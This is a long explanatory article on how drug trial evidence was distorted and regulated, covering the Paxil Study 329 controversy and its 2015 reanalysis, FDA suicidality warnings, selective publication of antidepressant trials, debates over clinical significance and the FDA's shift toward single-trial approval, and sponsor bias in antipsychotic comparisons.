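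Some of the objections came from inside the company. Laden's first draft listed eight primary outcomes instead of two, and a company statistician, Rosemary Oakes, complained that this was misleading. In response, the writers relabelled all eight as "depression-related". McCafferty objected that the draft played down serious side effects and wrote a paragraph to correct this, but someone later weakened it. The paper's reviewers also raised doubts. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected it in 1999, and a reviewer for the journal that accepted it asked the authors to state the primary outcomes.

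McHenry and Jureidini could not establish who had introduced the main distortions. The documents are strong evidence that the company wanted to protect sales and controlled the manuscript, but they do not identify anyone who ordered the outcomes changed. Both researchers had a conflict of interest, because a law firm suing the company had paid them to analyse the documents. They made the documents they cited public, so readers can check their account.

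The company's public relations firm, Cohn & Wolfe, had planned a media campaign around the paper. After seeing the results, one of its staff wrote that the study had not really shown that Paxil worked in adolescents, and that this was not something to publicise. But in August 2001 everyone selling Paxil was sent a memo promising "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in depressed teenagers.

Other researchers then spread the error. McHenry and Jureidini found 153 articles that discussed whether Paxil had worked in Study 329. Of these, 68 repeated false claims that it had, another 54 could easily have misled a reader, and only 31 reported the result accurately.

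### Suicidal acts coded as "emotional lability"

Doctors in a trial describe each side effect in their own words. Someone then translates this into a standard term from a coding dictionary so that analysts can count similar events together. SmithKline Beecham used its own dictionary, and its staff coded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", which usually means rapid changes of mood. A doctor reading the table of side effects might therefore think that a girl who had taken an overdose had only been tearful.

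The company's own report listed six cases of emotional lability on Paxil, and its details showed that five of those patients had harmed themselves or developed suicidal thoughts. Jureidini and colleagues found three more such patients in the report's case descriptions, where company staff had filed them under other terms. In total, at least eight patients on Paxil and one on the placebo had harmed themselves or developed suicidal thoughts.

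Le Noury and colleagues later recoded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also included the period when patients were coming off their drugs. The number of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour depended heavily on who was counting:

| Count | Paxil (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company report, 1998 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
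| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The final row includes one "possible" case on imipramine and one on the placebo. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that other reasonable decisions, especially about three borderline patients, would give different totals. Paxil had the most cases in all three versions.

The way the 2001 paper grouped side effects also hid harms. It put psychiatric side effects in a "nervous system" category with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. It listed 115 events in this category on Paxil and 65 on the placebo. Excluding headaches and dizziness leaves 61 on Paxil and 15 on the placebo, which raises the ratio from less than 2 to about 4.

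The authors also listed only side effects that at least 5% of patients had. This can hide a common problem if coders split it between several terms. If 12 of the 93 Paxil patients had become agitated, that would be 13%. But if coders recorded four cases each of agitation, anxiety and nervousness, each term would fall below 5% and the table would omit all 12 cases.

Eleven patients on Paxil had events that the company's report classed as serious, compared with two on the placebo. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. McCafferty wrote in his paragraph for the paper that worsening depression, emotional lability and hostility were related or possibly related to treatment. The published version listed one patient's headache as the only serious event that a doctor had linked to Paxil.

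### The 2015 reanalysis and the authors' defence

Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the trial under an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials. Its founders invite companies to correct misreported trials, and if a company declines, independent researchers may publish a corrected version. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) did not agree that the 2001 paper was misleading. After negotiation, it let the team view about 77,000 pages of patient records through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing.

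The team spent about a thousand hours on the records and got through 93 of the 275 patients' files. They chose the files of everyone who had dropped out, plus those of eight other patients known to have become suicidal. In the Paxil patients' files they found 23 side effects that were missing from the company's listings. Overall they counted 481 side effects on Paxil, compared with 338 in the company's report and 265 in the 2001 paper.

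To judge whether the drug worked, they followed the protocol, which allowed researchers to compare Paxil with the placebo only if an overall test first found a difference among the three groups. No outcome passed that test. The company's report and the 2001 paper had omitted the overall test and compared each drug with the placebo anyway.

Nine of the original authors defended their work in a letter, which David Healy, one of the reanalysts, published with his reply (Healy, 2015, *Study 329*). They wrote that the academics, not the company, had added the extra outcomes, before anyone knew who had taken Paxil. They said the academics did this because child psychiatrists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale worked well in young people. They also pointed out that the two teams' efficacy figures agreed, so the dispute was about whether the added outcomes should count.

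They were right on that last point. But their reason for adding the outcomes is hard to accept, since two of the four came from the Hamilton scale itself. The company's report referred to an analysis plan written before the unblinding, but GSK never gave Le Noury and colleagues a copy, despite repeated requests. Healy replied that GSK had also described the study as negative when it submitted the results to the FDA in 2002, and that the FDA had agreed.

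The authors had a better case on side effects. The reanalysts used a coding dictionary that was not available during the trial, and it is unfair to blame the authors for that, although anyone could have found the suicidal patients in the company's report without it. The authors also objected that the reanalysts demanded statistical tests for benefits but ran none for harms. Healy answered that trials are never designed to detect harms adequately and that investigators are focused on other things, so a non-significant result is no reason to deny that harms are likely.

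The authors denied that the paper was ghostwritten. The dispute is partly over what "ghostwritten" means, because Laden's name appears in the paper. Her testimony that she wrote the first draft is harder to reconcile with the authors' statement that academics mainly wrote the paper.

The reanalysts had interests of their own. Healy had been an expert witness against GSK, and Jon Jureidini had done paid work for lawyers suing it. This doesn't undermine their finding on efficacy, because the company's own analysis gave the same numbers. Their count of suicidal events depended more on judgment, so it matters that they coded events blind and released their data.

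### The FDA's reclassification and the boxed warning

Regulators were concerned about suicidal behaviour well before the reanalysis. In June 2003 the British regulator told doctors not to use Paxil for depression in under-18s, and the FDA recommended against it the same month. That September an FDA scientist, Andrew Mosholder, estimated that Paxil could be causing about 8,500 extra suicide attempts a year among young Americans, according to Murgatroyd. Study 329 had the largest gap in suicidal events between drug and placebo of any trial he examined.

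Mosholder's superiors thought the companies' reports were too inconsistent to act on. One company might record an overdose as emotional lability while another counted a minor accident as self-harm, so errors could make a drug look either safer or more dangerous than it was. The FDA asked Kelly Posner and colleagues at Columbia University to have the events reclassified. Companies supplied descriptions of any event that might have been suicidal, including injuries recorded as accidents. Outside experts on suicide, who did not know which patients had taken a drug, then sorted the events into categories such as suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts and self-harm without intent to die.

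FDA analysts used the new classifications to pool 24 trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 young people. About 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered all antidepressants to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about the risk to children and adolescents, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

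The reclassification delayed the warning by several months, but it made the result much harder to dismiss. Critics could no longer attribute the result to one company's dictionary or to an assessor who expected the drugs to cause harm.

Researchers still disagree about whether the warning saved lives. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that antidepressant use among US adolescents fell by almost a third relative to earlier trends after the warnings and the publicity around them. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about a fifth, though deaths by suicide did not change. Critics replied that these poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024 and concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and probably increased suicides.

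The trials the FDA pooled compared similar groups over a few weeks, so they are good evidence that the drugs raised the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour early in treatment, but they were too small to measure deaths. Studies of whole populations can measure deaths, but many other things that could affect suicide rates also changed after 2004. George Dawson and Pies (2026) argue in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the drugs do not increase completed suicide among young people. That could be true even if the FDA was right about suicidal thoughts and attempts.

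Any harm from the warning also depends on which drug a young patient does not take as a result. The synthesis that found no clear benefit from Paxil found a clear benefit from fluoxetine (Prozac). A warning on every antidepressant could therefore protect some teenagers from a drug that probably would not have helped them while discouraging others from taking one that might.

### The settlement and the journal

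New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials of Paxil in children, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion. The settlement covered several drugs, and the charges included unlawfully promoting Paxil for patients under 18. Prosecutors also alleged that GSK had helped prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article about Study 329.

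The journal put no notice on the paper for another 13 years. *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026) lists formal requests for retraction from 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. Murgatroyd is a lawyer who had represented families of teenagers who died by suicide after taking Paxil. On September 8, 2025, he sued the journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. He argued that they were breaking consumer protection law by charging $41.50 to download a fraudulent article.

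On September 30 the journal attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a review is under way. Peter Doshi, a senior editor at *The BMJ*, complained in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* that the notice did not specify the concerns. Jureidini and Murgatroyd both thought the lawsuit had prompted the notice. The timing supports their view, but the Academy declined to discuss its review.

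Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case on March 24, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*. He found that Murgatroyd had no standing to sue because Murgatroyd had not plausibly shown that a journal article was a consumer good under the law. The judge did not rule on whether the article was accurate, and Murgatroyd may file again with a different legal argument. The journal had still not announced the outcome of its review.

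## How antidepressants were shown to work

Study 329 missed both of its primary endpoints, but one failed trial does not keep an antidepressant off the market. The FDA's standard required two successful trials and set no fixed limit on how many others could fail. This standard goes back to a 1962 law that required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of new drugs. According to AP (2026), FDA officials took this to mean at least two studies, so that the second could show that the first was not a fluke.

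### Two successes and any number of failures

A limit on failures would be hard to set, because trials of effective antidepressants often fail. Many depressed patients improve on a placebo, and the drugs add only modestly to that improvement. For a drug with a typical effect, a trial with 100 patients in each group would succeed only a little more than half the time. Some trials include an older antidepressant as a check. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial probably could not have detected an effective drug.

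But a standard that counts only successes becomes easier to meet as a company runs more trials. Suppose a drug is inert and has a 2.5% chance of beating the placebo by luck in each trial. To find the chance of at least two successes in *n* trials, subtract the chance of none and the chance of exactly one from 1:

1 − 0.975ⁿ − *n* × 0.025 × 0.975ⁿ⁻¹

| Trials of an inert drug | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two |
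|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 2.5% |

If a company runs ten trials, an inert drug therefore has the same chance of meeting the two-trial standard as it would have of succeeding in a single trial. Vilazodone, which the FDA approved in 2011, succeeded in two trials after failing in five. An inert drug would succeed in at least two of seven trials about 1.2% of the time, which is about 19 times as often as it would succeed in two out of two.

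FDA reviewers know about the failed trials and can take them into account. A company must file its plans with the agency before it tests an unapproved drug on people in the United States, and must report its unsuccessful trials when it applies for approval. Reviewers can also see which endpoint the company chose in advance and can rerun the analysis. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that this leaves less room to manipulate the results.

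Journal readers see only the trials that someone chose to write up and an editor chose to print. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes a worst case that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal imagined in 1979, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that succeeded by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. A reader who found two successful trials of a drug could not tell whether the company had run two or twenty.

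### The FDA's files and the journals

Rosenthal later helped measure how far antidepressant research had moved toward that worst case, in a study led by Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. They searched for a published article on each trial and compared any article's conclusion with the FDA's.

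| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the trial look positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) looked positive in the journals. Almost every successful trial was published, while only one in twelve failed trials was published as a failure.

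Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the average gap between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and about a third higher, 0.41, in the journals. For individual drugs, the journals' effect sizes were 11% to 69% higher than the FDA's.

This variation could mislead a doctor who was choosing between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalysed the same data, companies had published the results of every fluoxetine trial, but 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials had no published results. A drug could therefore look better than its rivals because more of its failed trials were unpublished.

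Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the 22 unpublished failures or journals had rejected them. Editors also prefer positive results, so some of this bias may not have been commercial. The 11 recast trials are harder to blame on editors, because their articles departed from the analysis planned in advance, as the Study 329 paper did.

Selective publication made antidepressants look better than they were, but all 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data. Of the 74 trials, 38 succeeded, whereas only about two would have succeeded by chance if the pills had all been inert. The actual success rate is roughly what one would expect from trials of ordinary size if the drugs had a real but modest effect.

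The bias was smaller for newer drugs. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also accurately reported seven of the other 15, compared with about one in ten unsuccessful trials of the older drugs. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The improvement followed new laws on registering trials, but four drugs are too few to establish what caused it.

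### Two points on the Hamilton scale

A trial can show convincingly that a drug has an effect too small for patients to notice. Suppose patients' scores on the Hamilton depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points and a drug beats the placebo by 2 points. With 100 patients in each group, the result would not be statistically significant, but with 500 it easily would be. With 2,000 in each group, even a half-point difference would be significant. A company that can afford to enrol more patients can therefore get a statistically significant result from a smaller effect, but the effect is clinically significant only if patients feel enough better.

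The Hamilton scale makes clinical significance hard to judge because its 52 points cover very different symptoms. Depressed mood counts for up to 4 points and sleep for up to 6, so a sedating drug could lower a patient's score without improving mood. The score might also understate the benefit of a drug that improved mood but upset sleep and digestion.

Irving Kirsch, a psychologist who studies placebo effects, used freedom of information law to get the FDA's data. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* summarises his first analysis, which covered six popular antidepressants. Patients on a placebo improved 82% as much as those on the drugs, an average difference of less than 2 points. In 2008, Kirsch and colleagues analysed 35 trials of four drugs and found that patients improved by an average of 9.6 points on the drugs and 7.8 on a placebo.

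Kirsch compared that 1.8-point gap with a 3-point threshold that the body that writes treatment guidelines for England's health service had used in 2004. The drugs reached the threshold only in the most severely depressed patients. The gap was larger in those patients mainly because they responded less to the placebo. Kirsch concluded that there was little reason to prescribe antidepressants to less severely depressed patients unless other treatments had failed.

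The guideline writers had not based their 3-point threshold on evidence about what patients notice. The planners of Study 329 had chosen 4 points. In 2015 Joanna Moncrieff and Kirsch used a study that matched Hamilton scores with doctors' overall impressions. They argued that a drug would need to beat the placebo by about 7 points for doctors to rate the difference as even a minimal improvement.

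Defenders of the drugs object that this compares an average difference between groups with a change in one person. An average benefit of 2 points could mean that every patient gains 2 points, which few would notice. It could also mean that one patient in six gains 12 points, which would transform their lives, and the rest gain nothing.

Andrea Cipriani and colleagues made the best-known case for the drugs in 2018. They pooled 522 published and unpublished trials of 21 antidepressants, with 116,477 patients. Every drug had a higher response rate than placebo, with a response usually defined as a drop of at least half in a patient's depression score. If 40 in 100 patients responded to a placebo, the results imply that between 48 and 59 would respond to a drug, depending on which one.

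Those figures describe much the same effect as the 2-point difference, though they sound more impressive. The overall effect size in Cipriani's analysis was 0.30, almost the same as Turner's figure from the FDA's files. Critics argue that counting responders exaggerates a small difference. A patient whose score falls from 24 to 12 counts as a responder, but one whose score falls to 13 does not, although the two are nearly equally well. Companies had also funded most of the trials, and Cipriani and colleagues rated only 18% of them as at low risk of bias.

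In 2022 Marc Stone of the FDA and colleagues, including Kirsch, published an analysis of individual records for 73,388 patients from 232 trials that companies had submitted to the agency between 1979 and 2016. Adults on a drug improved by an average of 1.75 points more than those on a placebo, close to Kirsch's earlier figure. But the individual results fitted a pattern of three overlapping groups, in which patients improved by about 16, 9 or 2 points. About 25% of patients on a drug fell into the group with the largest improvement, compared with 10% on a placebo. Stone and colleagues concluded that about 15% of patients get a substantial benefit from the drugs that a placebo would not have given them.

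The finding supports the defenders' argument that a small average benefit can hide large benefits for some patients, but it also implies that about 85% of patients take on the drug's side effects without gaining much beyond a placebo effect. The three groups come from a statistical model, so nobody can identify the individual patients in the 15%. Some of the difference between drug and placebo may also come from patients who noticed side effects, guessed they were on the drug and expected to improve.

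Both sides now largely agree on the average effect over six to eight weeks. They disagree about whether it justifies the side effects, which depends on the patient. Someone with severe depression might accept the side effects for a 15% chance of a large benefit, while someone with mild symptoms might prefer to try therapy first. Cosgrove and colleagues criticise an American Psychiatric Association guideline that recommended antidepressants even for mild depression. Everyone who wrote the guideline had ties to companies that made the drugs.

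The FDA has not set a minimum number of points by which an antidepressant must outperform placebo. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, says that an effect must be clinically meaningful "in FDA's judgment" and warns that a small but statistically significant effect in a large trial may not be. The agency has approved many antidepressants with an average advantage of about 2 points. The two-trial standard therefore required strong evidence that a drug had an effect but allowed that effect to be small.

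### Esketamine's second trial

In March 2019 the FDA approved esketamine, a nasal spray that Johnson & Johnson sells as Spravato, for treatment-resistant depression. Patients had to take it with an oral antidepressant. The company had run three four-week trials in which patients started a new antidepressant and used either esketamine or a placebo spray. In one, patients on esketamine improved by 4 points more than those on placebo on the Montgomery-Åsberg depression scale, which runs from 0 to 60. The other two narrowly missed statistical significance.

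For the second success, the FDA accepted a randomised withdrawal trial. Researchers treated patients with esketamine for 16 weeks, then randomly assigned those who had done well to continue or to switch to a placebo spray. Among patients in stable remission, 27% of those who continued relapsed, compared with 45% of those who switched. For earlier antidepressants, the FDA had wanted two successful short-term trials and had used withdrawal trials only to show that the benefit lasted.

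Turner, one of the critics, objected that the agency had lowered its usual standard and that a withdrawal trial tests something different from a standard trial. It enrols only people who have already done well on the drug, so it cannot show how many new patients would. Patients may also feel worse because they stopped the drug abruptly, and researchers could mistake that for a return of the depression.

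Esketamine also makes many patients feel detached from their bodies or surroundings for an hour or two. Patients who switched to the placebo could notice that this had stopped, and their expectations might then affect how they felt. The short trials have the same problem, because a patient who felt detached could guess that the spray was real.

FDA staff replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the withdrawal trial was adequate and well controlled, which is all the law requires. They also noted that the results of the unsuccessful trials leaned in esketamine's favour. The patients were seriously ill and had few other options, and the agency's outside advisers had voted 14 to 2 that the benefits outweighed the risks. The company's trials had not detected a withdrawal syndrome.

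There is a good general argument for the agency's position. As the FDA draft points out, two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than two identical ones, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. The argument is weaker for esketamine because the most obvious flaw in its trials, patients guessing their treatment, affected both. The draft gives an example of a trial that might not count at all, one where the drug's effects often reveal who is taking it and the endpoint is open to bias.

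Later evidence has strengthened the case that esketamine works in the short term. In January 2025 the FDA approved it for use without an oral antidepressant, after a four-week trial in which it beat a placebo spray by 5 to 7 points, depending on the dose. Patients in that trial could still guess which spray they had been given.

Cosgrove and colleagues note that experts don't agree on how to define treatment-resistant depression, including how many drugs a patient must try and whether therapy should come first. The company's trials required that at least two antidepressants had failed, and a stricter definition would have left fewer potential customers.

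### One trial as the default

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default require one trial plus confirmatory evidence to approve a drug. This changed more for psychiatry than for medicine as a whole. AP reported that the FDA had approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs over the previous five years on a single study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 more approvals had relied on one study than on any other number. Many of the drugs approved on one study were for cancer and rare diseases. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for about 20 years, told AP that the new policy would mainly affect common diseases. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* named neuropsychiatry among the fields in which the FDA had rarely approved drugs on one trial.

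Woodcock thought the change made sense because scientists who understand a disease well do not always need a second trial to know that a drug works. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, noted that a single very large trial can meet the statistical criteria behind the two-trial standard. A second trial also makes patients wait longer for drugs that work.

The case for a second trial is strongest when most of the drugs that companies test do not work. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and that a trial of a working drug succeeds 80% of the time. With one trial each, 80 working drugs and about 22 ineffective ones pass, so more than a fifth of the drugs that pass are ineffective. If each drug must succeed in both of two trials, 64 working drugs pass and probably no ineffective ones. The second trial therefore keeps out about 22 ineffective drugs and 16 working ones.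 If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, only about 3% of those that passed a single trial would be ineffective, and a second trial would be much harder to justify.

Depression is closer to the first case, because researchers do not fully understand what causes it or how antidepressants relieve it. Prasad and Makary wrote that the FDA might still require more than one trial if a drug's mechanism was "nebulous" or if the trial measured a "labile, short-term" outcome. Mood over six weeks is labile and short-term, so the new default might not apply to many antidepressants.

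The FDA issued its draft guide in June 2026, explaining in more detail when one trial would be enough. A company would generally need either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial. Strong evidence could come from trials of approved drugs in the same class, which would help a company making another drug similar to Prozac. A company making a new kind of antidepressant would probably need the highly persuasive trial. In the draft, the FDA warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient when scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well.

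The number of failed trials matters even more under a one-trial standard. In ten trials, an inert drug has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once and a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least twice. To address this, the draft requires reviewers to weigh all relevant trials and notes that a sound trial showing no effect could cast doubt on a successful one, but it sets no limit on failures. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the policy would also shift the balance of power toward companies. They used to have to argue that one trial was enough, but now the FDA would have to explain why it wanted a second.

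Other critics objected to how the FDA made the policy. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked in Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, whether Prasad and Makary had consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the FDA's drug centre in 2025, said he left partly because of the policy and the way the agency announced it. After Prasad and Makary had both left the agency, Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, warned that the FDA might return to requiring two trials in most cases.

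The June draft kept one trial as the default, so the policy has outlasted the officials who wrote it, at least for now. Its legal status is less clear, because in July the FDA told Diana DeGette, a member of Congress, that some of Makary's informal announcements were not guidance and did not communicate the agency's policy. *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (DeGette, 2026) does not specify which announcements the agency meant.

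Public comments on the draft were due by September 22, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). By early December the FDA had not announced a final version. Until it does, its 1998 guidance formally remains in place, and a company that wants an antidepressant approved on the basis of one trial has to ask the agency whether one is enough.

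## Why each company's antipsychotic beat its rivals

The FDA can approve a drug that works no better than those already on sale. Doctors choosing among approved drugs therefore need trials that compare them directly. Drug companies have paid for most of these trials in schizophrenia.

Antipsychotics relieve symptoms of schizophrenia such as hallucinations and delusions. The older ones often cause stiffness, tremor and restlessness. In the 1990s companies brought out a second generation, promising fewer of these movement problems, and by 2005 the newer drugs had 90% of the US market. Eli Lilly sold olanzapine (Zyprexa), Janssen sold risperidone (Risperdal) and AstraZeneca sold quetiapine (Seroquel). The results of trials of these drugs contradicted each other, as Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) pointed out in the title of their review, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats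 Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*.

### Sponsors won 27 of 30 comparisons

Heres and colleagues found 42 reports of randomised trials that compared second-generation antipsychotics, 33 of them sponsored by companies. They hid the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30 (90%), they chose the sponsor's drug.

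Two rival drugs cannot each be better than the other. If sponsorship made no difference and rival companies ran similar numbers of trials, the sponsor's drug would win about half of them. The chance of it winning at least 27 out of 30 would then be less than one in 100,000. A 90% success rate against a placebo would be weaker evidence that sponsorship matters, because it might only mean that companies test good drugs.

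The doctors' rating scale did not allow for a tie. If an abstract described two drugs as about equal but gave one minor advantages, that drug counted as the winner. The 90% figure therefore shows how often abstracts favored the sponsor's drug, but not how strongly they favored it.

Each drug could also be better than its rivals in some respect. If olanzapine controlled symptoms best and ziprasidone, Pfizer's drug, caused the least weight gain, Lilly could run trials on symptoms while Pfizer ran trials on weight, and each drug would fairly win its maker's trials. Heres and colleagues question the value of such trials when the result is already known.

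### The rival's dose

A company that compares its drug with a rival's has to choose a dose of each. Too much of the rival's drug causes extra side effects, and too little makes it less effective.

*Design and Reporting Modifications in Industry-Sponsored Comparative Psychopharmacology Trials* (Safer, 2002) describes at least eight trials, sponsored by three companies, that compared a newer antipsychotic with at least 20 mg a day of haloperidol, an older drug customarily given at 4 to 10 mg. Higher doses of haloperidol work no better but cause more movement problems, so the newer drug was almost certain to appear to cause fewer. Safer chose his examples to illustrate design problems, so they do not show how common those problems were.

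Makers of the newer drugs also chose the doses of each other's products in their own trials. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses only added side effects. Janssen, which made risperidone, used 2 to 6 mg in its trials, but Heres and colleagues found that its competitors consistently used more risperidone in theirs, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Three trials of rival drugs capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

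The speed of dose increases also affects how drugs compare. Doctors have to raise risperidone in steps but can start olanzapine at a full dose, so in a short trial olanzapine has more time to work at that dose. Raising a dose too fast makes side effects more likely. In one antidepressant trial that Safer describes, a third of the patients on the rival drug, Paxil, were taking 50 mg a day by the seventh week.

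### Patients, scales and side effects

Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs were first compared with it. Some patients in those trials may already have tried risperidone without success, which would bias the comparison against it. The trial reports seldom stated whether researchers had excluded such patients.

A trial's length can also favour one drug. Clozapine, which doctors use when other antipsychotics have failed, can take up to a year to reach its full effect. A six- or eight-week trial could therefore make a faster drug look as good as clozapine.

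Researchers also decide how close two drugs must be to count as equal. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that one drug is not worse than another by more than a set margin. Two trials of ziprasidone required it to keep just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival lowered symptom scores by 20 points, ziprasidone could pass even if its true effect might be only a little more than 12 points.

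The choice of scale can hide a side effect. Researchers sponsored by risperidone's maker compared patients' worst scores for movement problems during a trial and found that 2 to 6 mg of risperidone caused no more problems than a placebo. But the patients had taken antipsychotics for a long time and had stopped only shortly before the trial, so some patients on the placebo probably still had movement problems from their earlier drugs. Safer argues that the result misled many people into thinking these doses did not cause such problems.

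The way researchers ask about side effects can matter even more. Reported rates of sexual problems on Prozac and similar antidepressants range from 2% to 73%, depending mainly on whether researchers ask general or specific questions. Safer found that the makers of these drugs tended to ask general questions, while competitors whose drugs caused fewer sexual problems asked specific ones.

### How two honest trials can disagree

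Suppose that two antipsychotics, A and B, are equally good and have the same effects at each dose:

| Dose of either drug | Patients who improve | Patients who develop tremor |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 5% |
| Medium | 55% | 10% |
| High | 55% | 25% |

Company A compares a medium dose of A with a high dose of B. It truthfully reports that the drugs work equally well but that B causes more than twice as much tremor. Company B compares a medium dose of B with a low dose of A and truthfully reports that B helps more patients. With 200 patients in each group, both differences would be statistically significant. In Company B's trial, B would also cause more tremor than A, 10% compared with 5%, but that difference would narrowly miss significance.

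Lilly and Janssen each ran a trial comparing olanzapine with risperidone. The Pharma Letter reported the doses in Lilly's trial, and Conley and Mahmoud (2001) published Janssen's as *A Randomized Double-Blind Study of Risperidone and Olanzapine*. *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter responding to Heres and colleagues, gives the number of measures on which the drugs did not differ.

| | Lilly's trial | Janssen's trial |
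|---|---|---|
| Patients | 339 | 377 |
| Length | 28 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Average dose of olanzapine | 17.2 mg | 12.4 mg |
| Average dose of risperidone | 7.2 mg | 4.8 mg |
| Efficacy measures showing no difference | 21 of 25 | 33 of 37 |
| Drug favoured in the abstract | Olanzapine | Risperidone |

Each company's trial used doses that suited its own drug, but all four average doses fell within the ranges that the American Psychiatric Association later recommended. Lilly also had an excuse for its higher doses of risperidone, because the evidence for lower ones was probably not available when it planned the trial.

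The results were much closer than the abstracts suggested. Both trials found no difference between the drugs on most measures, including the primary endpoints in Janssen's trial. Each abstract emphasised the few measures on which the sponsor's drug did better. A doctor who read only the abstracts would have thought the trials contradicted each other, even though the full papers mostly agreed.

### How much the design matters

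Heres and colleagues could not prove that doses or other design choices changed any result, because that would require repeating a trial without the suspected flaw. They described most of the flaws as subtle and did not think sponsors had meant to mislead anyone. But they relied on published reports, which are unlikely to reveal a sponsor's intentions.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) came closer to such a test by comparing trials of the same drugs that had different funders. Wyeth, for example, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the others in its trial was about 49% larger when its maker was involved.

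But the doses, trial lengths and patient characteristics that Oostrom could measure explained only about 4% of this gap, with a wide margin of error. Selective publication, which also inflated antidepressant results in medical journals, probably explained much more. The gap was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone, which made up about a quarter of the sample.

This weakens but doesn't refute the case that companies win mainly by choosing unfair doses. Oostrom measured how well drugs relieved symptoms, but too high a dose often causes harm through side effects. She also used the same outcomes for every trial, so her estimate leaves out any slant in the wording of abstracts.

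Some of the differences between the drugs may be real. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine relieved symptoms better than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. These results support the first two claims in the title of Heres and colleagues' paper and contradict the third.

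### CATIE, the publicly funded trial

Companies had also compared the newer drugs with older ones. According to Psychiatric Times, a review of 59 trials found that the ones sponsored by the newer drugs' makers were more likely to find those drugs superior.

The US National Institute of Mental Health, which had no drug to sell, paid for a comparison called CATIE. *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reported its main results. Researchers at 57 US sites randomly assigned 1,493 patients to one of four newer drugs or to perphenazine, an older one. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. The companies donated the drugs and advised on the doses of their own products but had no other role.

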